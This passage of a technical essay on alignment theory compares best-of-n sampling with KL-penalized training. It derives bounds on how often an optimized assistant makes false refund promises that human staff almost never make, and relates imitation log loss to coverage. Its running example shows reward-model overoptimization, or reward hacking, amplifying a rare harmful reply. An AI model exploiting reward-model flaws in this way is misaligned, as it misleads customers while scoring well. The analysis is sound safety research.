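### When best-of-n and the tilt coincide

In practice, though, best-of-n and KL-penalized training often give similar results, and theorists have found conditions under which they should. The winning percentile u has density n u^(n−1) = n exp[(n−1) log u], so best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, with log u as the reward and λ = 1/(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) makes this connection and shows that best-of-n is essentially KL-penalized training with a transformed reward that preserves the ranking.

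When both use the original reward, best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized reinforcement learning produce exactly the same distribution only if that reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u, where u is the response's reward percentile written as a fraction. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for rewards without ties. Under such a reward, moving from the 25th percentile to the 50th is worth as much as moving from the 50th to the top, and reward models are not trained to have this property.

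Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n and the tilt become close as replies get longer, assuming that tokens are independent, the reward is a sum over tokens, and n is the exponential of the KL budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to Markov models, in which each token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and show that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the length, goes to zero. But with this n, a budget of ten nats already requires about 22,000 draws. Dividing by the length also hides differences that matter here, since a large change in behaviour can be small per token.

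Best-of-n and a tilt can behave very differently on a single decision, even at the same KL from B. In the refund example from the previous section, B makes a false promise in 0.1% of replies. Best-of-10 raises that rate to 1.0%, with a KL from B of 0.89 nats. The KL would be 1.40 without ties, but many replies are tied. A tilt with the same KL, which requires a λ of about 1.10, raises the rate to 3.7%. Its predicted satisfaction is slightly higher than best-of-10's, at 6.99 against 6.97, but its expected true reward, which includes the hidden damage, is 3.27 against 5.98.

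The tilt does worse because it depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. If the reward model scored a false promise at 20 instead of 10, best-of-10 would behave as before, but with the same λ, false promises would appear in 99.7% of the tilt's replies.

Two methods can differ in this way and still have similar trade-off curves. Beirami and colleagues work through a model with three outputs, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-n and the tilt have very close curves of win rate (how often a policy's reply beats one from B) against KL, although the distributions behind the curves can differ greatly. Comparing methods on such curves therefore provides little information about which rare replies each method makes common.

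### Choosing n and softening the choice

A bound of n on the density ratio is useful only while n is small, and true reward may start to fall well before the bound becomes worthless. Sriraman and Block (2026) give the most favourable theoretical result for plain best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate under the true reward if the reward model seldom misorders two typical replies from B. Huang and colleagues had earlier compared methods by expected true reward and found best-of-n inferior to a variant with a chi-squared penalty.

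A reward model can easily meet the condition and still have a dangerous flaw. Suppose it ranks false refund promises above everything else and orders all other replies perfectly. If B makes such promises in one reply in a thousand, the reward model misorders only about 0.2% of pairs, yet best-of-1,000 will usually select a reply containing one. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking at large n, and they propose a regularized version whose performance provably does not decay as n grows.

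*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces soft best-of-n, which takes n draws from B and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As λ goes to zero this becomes best-of-n, and as λ grows it becomes a plain sample from B. For a fixed λ, more draws bring it closer to the tilt. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 0.5, 14 draws guarantee a divergence under 0.1 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 55,000 draws, which is unsurprising because the tilt can then multiply a reply's probability by up to 22,000.

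Softening tightens the density-ratio bound too. Suppose rewards run from 0 to R. A draw competes with n−1 others, each with at least exp(−R/λ) times its own weight, so the ratio is at most

n / [1 + (n−1) exp(−R/λ)]

which is never above n or exp(R/λ). With 100 draws, R = 1 and λ = 0.5, it is 6.9 instead of 100. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this expression.

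Best-of-n and its soft version also have upper bounds on how much true reward they lose compared with the best possible policy. For best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any reply. For the soft version, it depends on an average error under B that weights large errors more heavily, though less so as λ rises. Softening also adds λ log C to the bound, where 1/C is B's probability of giving one of the truly best replies. The bounds therefore favour a larger λ when the reward model is poor and plain best-of-n when it is perfect. Because these are only upper bounds, the actual losses may not come in the same order.

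An experiment by Aminian and colleagues fits the prediction. They generated replies with the one-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the fall.

Khalaf and colleagues instead randomize the number of draws. Their best-of-Poisson method takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws, averaging μ, and returns the best. The winning percentile u has density (1 + μu) exp[μ(u−1)], so the largest density ratio is μ + 1, the same as the average number of draws. When the reward is the percentile, the method's KL from B is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilt with the same expected reward. A tilt of the raw scores can be a very different policy from this tilt of the percentiles.

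A theorem in the same work states that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward changes direction at most once as n or μ increases. This is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose replies are good only if they fall between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good reply 61% of the time at n = 3, about 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, as it would for a reward model that is reliable up to some point and misleading beyond it.

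Khalaf and colleagues use this theorem to build HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the turning point using a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. In a synthetic test, they generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and, only among the top 5%, made the proxy reward rise as the true reward fell. At about 50 draws and above, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n.

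A more realistic test used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. The proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons it had labeled, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. Tuning n, μ or λ avoided the decline where overoptimization appeared. If the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to use B without optimization. These results all concern average reward. A disastrous reply with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 1% chance of appearing among 12,600 replies to a prompt, so HedgeTune would nearly always set n for that prompt using data that contain no such reply.

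## Chaining the bounds from human to imitator to optimized policy

Density ratios and KL budgets limit how far P moves from B. But the company wants to know how often the optimized assistant (P) can do something that the staff (H) almost never do. Answering that requires combining a bound that relates H to B with one that relates B to P, and some pairs of bounds can't be combined.

Suppose the staff are now very careful and falsely promise a refund in only one reply in a billion, while the imitator does so in one reply in a thousand. Call this event E. For all other replies, B's probabilities are H's scaled down by a tenth of a percent. KL(H‖B), written ε from here on, is then about 0.001 nats. The reward model scores false promises above everything else and gives all other replies the same score. Best-of-100 sends a false promise whenever at least one of its draws contains one, so

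P(E) = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If the company could sample from the staff themselves, the same procedure would send one in about ten million replies.

### The imitator's error where the optimizer goes

For any reply, log(P/H) = log(P/B) + log(B/H). Averaging both sides under P gives an exact identity:

KL(P‖H) = KL(P‖B) + average under P of log(B/H)

The first term on the right compares two models, so a developer can estimate it. The second is the imitator's error, log(B/H), averaged over the replies that the optimized assistant sends. Training on log loss reduces a different average, that of −log(B/H) over the replies that the staff write.

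In the example, log(B/H) is 13.8 for a false promise and −0.001 for any other reply, so its average depends almost entirely on how often false promises occur.

| Replies averaged over | Share that are false promises | Average of log(B/H), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | 0.0000001% | −0.001 |
| Imitator (B) | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| Best-of-100 (P) | 9.5% | 1.31 |

KL(P‖B) is 0.34 nats here, so KL(P‖H) is about 1.66 nats. Most of that comes from an imitation error that hardly affects the loss.

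The second term can also be negative. In the earlier example, the imitator opens 60% of its replies with an apology, while the staff open only 50% that way. If optimization removes all the apologies and changes nothing else, KL(P‖B) is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, but KL(P‖H) is only −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. The difference is negative because optimization favored replies without apologies, which the imitator produces less often than the staff do. A reward model with errors gives no reason to expect this in general, and an optimizer that favors unusual high-scoring replies may well favor ones that the imitator produces more often than the staff do.

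### Two small divergences and an infinite one

With an ordinary distance, the distance from P to H is at most the distance from P to B plus the distance from B to H. KL divergence does not satisfy this triangle inequality, and Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose the trusted human H never takes some action, while the imitator B and the optimized policy P both take it with probability t/2, for some small positive t. Then KL(P‖B) is zero because P and B are identical, and KL(H‖B) is −ln(1 − t/2), which is less than t. But KL(P‖H) is infinite because P sometimes takes an action that H never takes.

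So no formula can bound KL(P‖H) using only the two divergences that training and regularization keep small. But the example may not describe a danger, since the optimizer has done nothing and the forbidden act has a probability of only t/2. KL(P‖H) is infinite there because P gives some probability to an event that is impossible under H, and any such probability, however small, makes it infinite. In the refund example, KL(P‖H) is only 1.66 nats, yet the assistant makes a false promise in nearly a tenth of its replies. A company that cares about E should therefore look for a bound on P(E), which may exist even when KL(P‖H) is unbounded.

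Switching to another measure of difference doesn't necessarily restore the triangle inequality. Chi-squared and Rényi divergences also lack it, as *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) notes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) recovers a version for KL within a restricted set of distributions, where one divergence is at most a constant times the sum of the other two. But the restriction excludes the cases that matter for the safety argument. If P and B stay fixed while the staff become ever more careful, so that H(E) approaches zero, KL(P‖H) grows without limit while KL(P‖B) and KL(H‖B) barely change, so no fixed constant can make the bound hold in all these cases.

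### Bounding KL(P‖H) with more information about the imitator

The identity suggests what extra information would be enough. If B(x) is at most C times H(x) for every reply x, then log(B/H) is never above log C, and neither is its average under P. Hence

KL(P‖H) ≤ KL(P‖B) + log C

In the example, C is a million, so log C is 13.8 and the bound is 14.2 nats, while the true value is 1.66 nats. The bound is loose because it treats every reply as if the imitator were a million times more likely than the human to produce it.

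C can't be less than one, because the probabilities under B and H each sum to one. It can equal one only if B copies H exactly, or if B can leave some probability unassigned and ask for help instead, as Cohen and colleagues propose.

An average over the imitator's replies can replace the worst case. The tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function g of the reply:

average of g under P ≤ KL(P‖B) + log [average of exp(g) under B]

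This is the earlier result about the exponential tilt in another form. KL-penalized training with λ = 1 and g as the reward can't score higher than the tilt does, and the tilt's score is the logarithm on the right. Now let g be log(B/H), as though the optimizer were rewarded for finding the replies that the imitator overrates most. The average of B/H under B is 1 + χ²(B‖H), where χ²(B‖H) is the chi-squared divergence of B from H. Substituting into the identity gives

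KL(P‖H) ≤ 2 KL(P‖B) + log [1 + χ²(B‖H)]

*Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) proves this inequality in the same way and uses it to analyse sampling algorithms. In the refund example, χ²(B‖H) is about 1,000 and the bound is 7.6 nats, which is about half the previous bound but more than four times the true value.

Both bounds belong to one family. Replacing g with s × log(B/H), for any positive s, and dividing by s gives

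KL(P‖H) ≤ (1 + 1/s) KL(P‖B) + R(B‖H)

where R is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + s. With s = 1 this is the chi-squared bound, and as s grows it becomes the bound with log C. A smaller s puts less weight on the largest ratios, at the price of counting KL(P‖B) more times. In the example s = 1/3 works best among simple fractions. The Rényi divergence of order 4/3 is only 0.28 nats, and the bound is 4 × 0.344 + 0.282 = 1.66, equal to the true value to two decimal places.

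*Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* (2023) describes a weakened triangle inequality for Rényi divergences, with a higher order and an extra multiplicative factor. In one case, which *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* uses in a proof, the order-2 divergence of P from H is at most 4/3 times the order-3 divergence of P from B plus the order-4 divergence of B from H. For the refund example, the bound is 4.51 + 11.51 = 16.02 nats, which is again almost exact. The order-2 divergence directly bounds an event's probability under P, so P(E) is at most √(H(E) × exp(16.02)), or 9.5%.

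To turn a limit K on KL(P‖H) into a limit on P(E), group the replies into those with a false promise and those without, and find the largest P(E) whose two-outcome divergence is at most K. A simpler formula is nearly as good:

P(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln [1/H(E)]

When H(E) is one in a billion, the denominator is 20.7, so the chi-squared bound of 7.6 nats allows false promises in up to about 40% of replies, and the bound with log C allows them in up to about 71%. A company would learn little from either bound, though both rule out an assistant that makes false promises in every reply.

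### Bounding the event directly

Another way to chain the bounds avoids KL(P‖H) and uses the imitation error that log loss does control. It uses the Hellinger distance D between B and H, which, unlike KL, is an ordinary distance between lists of square roots of probabilities.

√B(E) is the length of the list of √B(x) for replies in E, by Pythagoras, and √H(E) is the length of the corresponding list for H. The difference between the two lists has length at most D, so

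√B(E) ≤ √H(E) + D

The squared Hellinger distance D² between H and B is at most KL(H‖B). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this bound for use with distributions over whole trajectories. To prove it, let A be the sum of √(H(x)B(x)) over x, so that D² = 2 − 2A. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so KL(H‖B) ≥ −2 log A. Since −log A ≥ 1 − A, KL(H‖B) is at least 2 − 2A, which equals D².

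If the optimizer has a bounded density ratio, so that P(x) ≤ c × B(x) for every reply, then

P(E) ≤ c × (√H(E) + √ε)²

With c = 100, H(E) = 10^(−9) and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10.0%, and the true figure is 9.5%. The calculation doesn't require knowing how much the imitator overestimates the probability of false promises. The same argument works for any cost between 0 and 1 if the expected costs under P and H replace P(E) and H(E).

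The bound is nearly exact, but it guarantees little. √H(E) is about 0.00003 and √ε is about 0.032, so the staff's record contributes almost nothing to the bound, which would still be 10% if the staff never made a false promise. Once H(E) is far below ε, the bound is roughly cε, and more care from the staff barely lowers it. To guarantee at most one false promise in a million replies, with the same staff and the same 100 draws, the company would need an ε of about five billionths of a nat.

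For best-of-n and an event that humans never produce, the result is even simpler. An imitation error of ε leaves B with a probability of at least e^(−ε) of avoiding E on each draw. All n draws avoid it with probability at least e^(−nε), and so

P(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−nε)

The number of draws n and the imitation error ε matter only through their product nε. Here nε is 0.1 and the limit is 9.5%, which best-of-100 reaches.

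A KL budget can also be combined with log loss, even though KL has no triangle inequality. The loss caps B(E) at about 0.1%, and the two-outcome formula then gives the largest P(E) within the budget. In the example, best-of-100 only moves probability between false promises and everything else, so it already has the largest P(E) possible at its KL of 0.34 nats, and the formula again gives 9.5%. This is a special case. If the reward model also ranks all the harmless replies, with no ties, P(E) stays at 9.5%, but KL(P‖B) rises from 0.34 to 3.6 nats because best-of-100 now also selects among harmless replies. A KL budget doesn't separate this selection from probability moved onto false promises.

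| What is known about B and H | What is known about P and B | Limit on P(E), harmless replies tied | Limit on P(E), harmless replies ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is at most 1,000,000 times H | KL(P‖B) | 71% | 86% |
| B is at most 1,000,000 times H | P is at most 100 times B | 10% | 10% |
| Chi-squared of B from H is 1,000 | KL(P‖B) | 40% | 71% |
| Rényi divergence of order 4/3 is 0.28 | KL(P‖B) | 9.5% | 74% |
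| ε is 0.001 | P is at most 100 times B | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| ε is 0.001 | KL(P‖B) | 9.5% | 62% |
| ε is 0.001 | P is best-of-100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The true figure is 9.5% in both of the last two columns. Whenever P's density ratio is known, the limit is close to the true figure, even if only ε is known about the imitator. The limits based on KL(P‖B) are tight only when all of the divergence comes from the change in the bad event's probability.

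### What log-loss training supplies

Log loss is evidence about only one quantity in the table, ε. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it is no evidence about P. The ratio c has to come from the optimizer's design, and it is known for best-of-n and quantilizers.

Even ε is known only within wide bounds. A model's loss is the only certain upper bound on its ε, and the amount by which a better model reduces that loss is a lower bound. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity on OpenAI's code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model. The recent model's divergence from the code's writers can't be negative, so GPT-3.5's was at least about 0.23. The recent model's divergence could be anything from zero to 0.76. With 100 draws, the bound on P(E) is informative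 only if ε is well below 0.01 for the whole output, and published losses can't establish that.

The loss is also an average over questions, so an average divergence of 0.001 nats could mean perfect imitation on 999 of 1,000 questions and a divergence of 1 nat on the other. On that question B could make a false promise 63% of the time, and best-of-100 would almost always send one. If customers who want a refund learn to ask that question, the average over the staff's old inbox is no longer relevant.

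Log loss does not establish the premises of the other bounds. Suppose the staff made false promises in one reply in a trillion instead of one in a billion, while the imitator stayed the same. ε would change by less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, but the largest ratio of B to H would rise from a million to a billion, and chi-squared from about a thousand to about a million. Two imitators can therefore have losses that no test could tell apart, yet differ a thousandfold in the quantities used to bound KL(P‖H).

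Collecting more human data doesn't easily fix this either. An upper limit on B/H requires a lower limit on H for every reply that B might give. If a reply never appears in the staff's records, its probability under H might be one in a billion or zero, so the ratio might be a million or infinite. The bound with ε avoids this problem because it needs only an upper limit on H(E), which an assumption about the staff's conduct can provide.

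We can also obtain that bound by limiting the squared Hellinger distance D² directly, because the argument uses ε only as an upper limit on D². An imitator that gives zero probability to something the staff occasionally write has an infinite ε but may have a small D. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives this unboundedness of the log loss as a reason for working with Hellinger distance, and its bound on D² depends on the number of demonstrations and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 11 billion. Guaranteeing a D² of 0.001 by counting candidates would then take about 22 trillion replies. Real networks presumably do much better than this bound, which treats every setting as a separate candidate, but it is hard to say by how much.

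### Longer replies

So far, ε has been the divergence for a whole reply, which is the sum of its tokens' expected divergences. Suppose instead that each token contributes 0.001 nats, the figure used earlier for the whole reply. Let E be the event that the reply contains at least one token that the staff would never write at that point. The table gives the resulting limits. Its last column is for an imitator that never overstates a token's probability by more than 1%, whatever came before it.

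| Tokens | ε for the whole reply | Limit on B(E) | Limit on P(E), best-of-100 | Largest B/H at 1% per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% | about 21,000 |

KL adds up over tokens, while density ratios multiply. The logarithm of a ratio also adds up, as does log(1 + χ²) if its per-token limit holds after every possible opening. For an excellent imitator with a density ratio of at most 1.01 per token, C is about 20 for a 300-token reply, and the bound on KL(P‖H) exceeds KL(P‖B) by about 3 nats. If the limit is 1.1 per token, C is about 2.6 trillion. The optimizer's ratio c also multiplies over tokens if the optimizer selects token by token instead of choosing among whole replies.

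Better training does not necessarily remove the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of language models with one adjustable parameter, in which one model matches the data exactly. They prove that, for sequences of T tokens and any method of choosing a model from this family using n examples, there is a case where KL(H‖B) is at least T/(4n) with probability at least 1/4. With 300 tokens and 10,000 examples, that is 0.0075 nats, and the limit for best-of-100 is then no better than 53%.

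Length also matters because of where each token's error is measured. Written token by token, the second term of the identity is a sum of log(B/H) averaged over openings that the optimized assistant writes, whereas log loss averages only over the staff's openings. Suppose the staff never begin a reply with "Great news!", the imitator does so once in a thousand replies, and half of those go on to promise a refund that the company won't give. The greeting adds 0.001 nats to the loss, but what follows it adds nothing, because no human reply contains the greeting. An optimizer that favours the greeting therefore writes more replies from an opening after which the imitator's errors were never corrected.

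Robotics researchers see the same problem in plain imitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations missing from the demonstrations, where the robot's next action may be worse. The survey concludes that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once the policy acts on its own. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* reviews an older analysis in which the resulting loss of reward can grow with the square of the number of steps. A longer task gives the imitator more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong after an early one. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that such compounding can occur, using an environment with only three states.

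*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* avoids the square by comparing whole trajectories. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the imitator's expected total reward is lower by at most 4R × D², where R is the largest possible total reward and D is the Hellinger distance between complete trajectories. The number of steps does not appear in this bound. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the demonstrators were trained agents rather than people. With rewards rescaled to make episodes of different lengths comparable, the imitators' shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

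The whole-trajectory view also applies to the optimized policy. In the greeting example, every continuation of "Great news!" is part of a single event, in which the reply departs from anything the staff would write. The imitator's probability of that event is one in a thousand, however bad the continuations are, and best-of-100 raises it to at most 9.5%. The departure counts toward the bound once, not again for each later token. This works only if c and ε both refer to whole replies. For an assistant that acts over a long episode, both must refer to the whole episode, so ε includes every decision along the way.

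## Coverage: the guarantee that does carry over

To limit unwanted replies, a company needs to know that the imitator B does not greatly overstate the probability of anything the staff avoid. To find good replies, it also needs to know that B does not greatly understate the probability of anything the staff do well, because if B almost never produces an excellent reply that the staff sometimes write, the company will not find it in any practical number of draws. Log-loss training controls understatement well, and the resulting guarantee still holds after optimization.

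### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues measure understatement with the coverage profile. For any number N, it is the probability that a reply written by the staff is at least N times as likely under H as under B:

Cov_N(H‖B) = probability under H that H(x)/B(x) ≥ N

Small values mean good coverage. N corresponds roughly to the number of draws a company can afford.

Suppose 2% of the staff's replies guide a customer through recovering a locked account. The imitator writes such replies only 0.01% of the time, 200 times less often than the staff, and writes its other replies in the right relative proportions. Cov_N is 2% for every N up to 200 and zero beyond that. KL(H‖B) is 0.086 nats.

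A small KL(H‖B) guarantees good coverage. Let ρ stand for H(x)/B(x). The average of 1/ρ under H is the total probability that B gives to replies the staff could write, so it is at most one. Therefore

KL(H‖B) = average under H of log ρ ≥ average under H of [log ρ − 1 + 1/ρ]

The bracket is never negative, and it grows with ρ once ρ exceeds one. Wherever ρ is at least N, the bracket is at least log N − 1 + 1/N, so the average is at least Cov_N times that amount. Dividing gives, for N above e,

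Cov_N(H‖B) ≤ KL(H‖B) / (log N − 1 + 1/N) ≤ KL(H‖B) / log(N/e)

At N = 200 the bound is 2.0%, which is almost exact. At N = 10 it is 6.6%, while the true value is 2%.

The bound is much less useful for long replies. With a KL(H‖B) of 6 nats, as in the 300-token example, we would need an N of e^61, or about 3 × 10^26, to guarantee that B badly understates at most a tenth of the staff's replies. Chen and colleagues show that no general bound based on KL can do much better. But models trained on log loss usually have far better coverage than their KL suggests.

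### Finding good replies by sampling

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for any reward between 0 and 1 when Cov_M(H‖B) is at most one half. With at least 2M log(1/δ) draws, best-of-n has an expected reward at most Cov_M(H‖B) + δ below the staff's.

The proof can use an imaginary filter that passes each draw x with probability H(x)/(M × B(x)), or with certainty if that number exceeds one. Replies for which H(x)/B(x) is less than M pass in the same proportions as the staff write them. On a given question, each draw passes with probability at least (1 − Cov_M)/M, which is at least 1/(2M), so the chance that all n draws fail is at most e^(−n/(2M)), which equals δ. Nobody could run this filter, because H(x) is unknown, but whenever some draw passes, best-of-n returns a reply that scores at least as high.

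In the locked-account example, 1,843 draws are enough to come within 0.01 of the staff. With 19 draws, the guarantee is only to come within 0.03, because it does not cover the account-recovery replies.

Coverage is also necessary, because poor coverage always leaves some task on which best-of-n fails. Suppose the reward is 1 for replies that the staff are at least 2n times as likely to give as B is, and 0 for all others. A single draw from B earns this reward with at most 1/(2n) of the staff's probability, so n draws earn it at most half as often as the staff do. With 100 draws, the imitator produces an account-recovery reply about 1% of the time, compared with 2% for the staff. This task is a worst case, though. If some other reply would help the customer just as well, the company loses nothing. Similarly, for a mathematics problem where only the answer matters, B needs to cover the correct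 answer but not any particular way of reaching it.

Unlike KL, coverage can be chained. Let T be a policy that does some task well. If T(x)/B(x) is at least M, then either T(x)/H(x) exceeds k or H(x)/B(x) is at least M/k. In the second case, T gives the reply at most k times the probability that H does. Hence

Cov_M(T‖B) ≤ k × Cov_(M/k)(H‖B) + Cov_k(T‖H)

Suppose the staff fix a certain billing fault in 10% of their attempts, and let T be the distribution of their successful replies. No reply is more than ten times as likely under T as under H, so with k = 10 the last term is zero. If B understates the probability of only 0.5% of the staff's replies by a factor of 100 or more, then at most 5% of replies drawn from T are at least 1,000 times as likely under T as under B. Drawing about 9,200 replies from B and selecting among them then fixes the fault at least 94% of the time, so the staff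 need to succeed only some of the time.

However, selection has to use an accurate reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from an imperfect reward model grows with the square root of the number of draws. Drawing more replies makes it more likely that the sample includes rare good ones, but also ones the reward model misjudges.

The theory is less complete for reinforcement learning. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many reward queries. Experiments do show that coverage matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that was first shown the correct derivation for a problem reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely sampled the whole chain of reasoning.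 Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that good initial coverage can also collapse during training, even with a KL penalty.

### Why coverage improves faster than log loss

Unlike KL, the coverage profile counts each omission without weighting it by severity. When a model fitted by counting misses an outcome with a true frequency of one in a thousand, KL(H‖B) is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1% at every N above one. In general, either the sample is large enough for the estimated frequency to be at least half the true one, or the outcome is so rare that missing it adds little to Cov_N. With probability 1−δ, Cov_N is therefore at most of order log(1/δ)/n, where n is now the number of training replies.

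Chen and colleagues extend this to any set of candidate models that includes an exact match for H. For the candidate with the highest likelihood on the training data, and up to constant factors,

Cov_N(H‖B) ≤ (fine complexity)/(n log N) + [coarse complexity + log(1/δ)]/n

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every candidate. The fine version requires a close approximation, while the coarse version lets log probabilities differ by an amount proportional to log N. Both terms tend to shrink as N grows. Neither includes the largest possible value of log(H/B), which appears in general bounds on KL and can grow with the length of the reply.

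The locked-account imitator shows why this works. In 10,000 training replies, about 200 deal with account recovery, and on each of those the imitator's log probability is 5.3 nats below that of an exact match. It gains only about 0.02 nats on each of the others, so it ends up roughly 860 nats behind. Chance variation in the training replies can't close a gap that large. The average of B/H under H is at most one, so a wrong candidate beats the exact match by k nats with probability at most e^(−k). Training therefore rejects candidates that badly understate the probability of many human replies, and the proof doesn't depend on how extreme the understatement is.

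For a simple family of next-token models, the resulting bound depends on reply length only through a logarithm. In the similar family described in the previous section, KL(H‖B) can grow in proportion to length. The logarithmic bound assumes that training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time, can produce coverage that worsens with length. Rescaling the updates to limit their size removes this dependence. If no candidate matches H, the one with the highest likelihood may cover H worse than another candidate does.

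Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiments show how KL and coverage differ. They trained small transformers on layered graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. Each prompt lists the connections in a graph, and the model has to write a path from start to finish. In 94% of the graphs, only one path is valid. Another 5% have many valid paths, and the demonstrator chooses among them by a rule that the model fails to learn. In the last 1%, the demonstrator picks one of 16 paths at random. KL grew with path length, but coverage at the end of training was about the same for all three depths.

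A rough calculation explains this. In the 5% of graphs with the hard rule, half the layers offer a choice of two nodes, and a model that guesses adds log 2 to the divergence at each of those layers. Averaged over all graphs, the total is 0.14 nats with 8 layers and 0.42 nats with 24. But the graphs with the hard rule add at most 5% to Cov_N, however long the paths are.

Coverage can even get worse as the loss falls. In another experiment, the demonstrator followed one rule on 90% of graphs and the opposite rule on 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. KL fell throughout training, while coverage first improved and then got worse. The table gives the arithmetic for two idealized models that always choose one of the two demonstrated paths.

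| How the model divides its choices | KL(H‖B) | Cov_5 | Success with 1 draw | Success with 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to each rule | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% to the common rule, 10% to the rare one | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has lower log loss, but a company that can take eight draws should prefer the first. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in a training method that skips the examples on which the model has already improved most. When they used it on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, success with one draw on the coding benchmark MBPP+ fell from 53.0% to 51.4%, while success within 16 draws rose from 74.7% to 78.8%. Across their benchmarks, accuracy after subsequent reinforcement learning rose by up to 3.9 percentage points.

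This method improves coverage but allows higher log loss, and therefore a higher KL(H‖B). This weakens the previous section's bounds on unwanted events, which depend on a small KL(H‖B).

### Performance with a KL penalty

KL-penalized reinforcement learning has its own performance guarantee, which uses KL(H‖B) directly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses an agent that first clones an expert and then maximizes reward with a KL penalty towards the clone. Write r(P) for the expected reward of P, and suppose training stops within s of the best possible penalized score. H is one of the policies that the optimizer could have chosen, so

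r(P) − λ KL(P‖B) ≥ r(H) − λ KL(H‖B) − s

Since KL(P‖B) is never negative, dropping it gives

r(P) ≥ r(H) − λ KL(H‖B) − s

The optimized policy is therefore at most λ KL(H‖B) + s worse than the human. With λ = 1, the first term of this bound is 0.086 points of predicted satisfaction for the locked-account imitator. If KL(H‖B) is 6 nats, the term is 6 points on a ten-point scale, so this guarantee, unlike coverage, still weakens with length. Reducing λ strengthens the guarantee but also lets P move further from B.

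For problems with finitely many states and actions, the same work shows that the clone's divergence from the expert falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. With a near-optimal expert, doubling the demonstrations halves the bound on how many further episodes the agent needs. The results extend to a reward learned from people's comparisons of the clone's behaviour, given enough comparisons and demonstrations. They assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that people's choices depend on it in a known way.

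Without such assumptions, the inequality holds only for the proxy reward. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The guarantee for the true reward is weaker by the average error under P minus the average error under H. KL(H‖B) does not bound this difference, because the difference depends on what P does.

Two later papers improve on parts of this approach. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain cloning from too few demonstrations can miss actions needed to match the demonstrator. Its proposed imitator spreads probability more widely where the data are sparse. This imitator covers the demonstrator's actions without performing worse than plain cloning before fine-tuning, and it made later reinforcement learning more efficient on simulated and real robots. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026)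 studies an agent that learns a reward separating its own behaviour from the expert's. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy, which can be a clone. For fixed penalties, the error bound falls in inverse proportion to both the number of demonstrations and the number of practice episodes.

### Performance without safety

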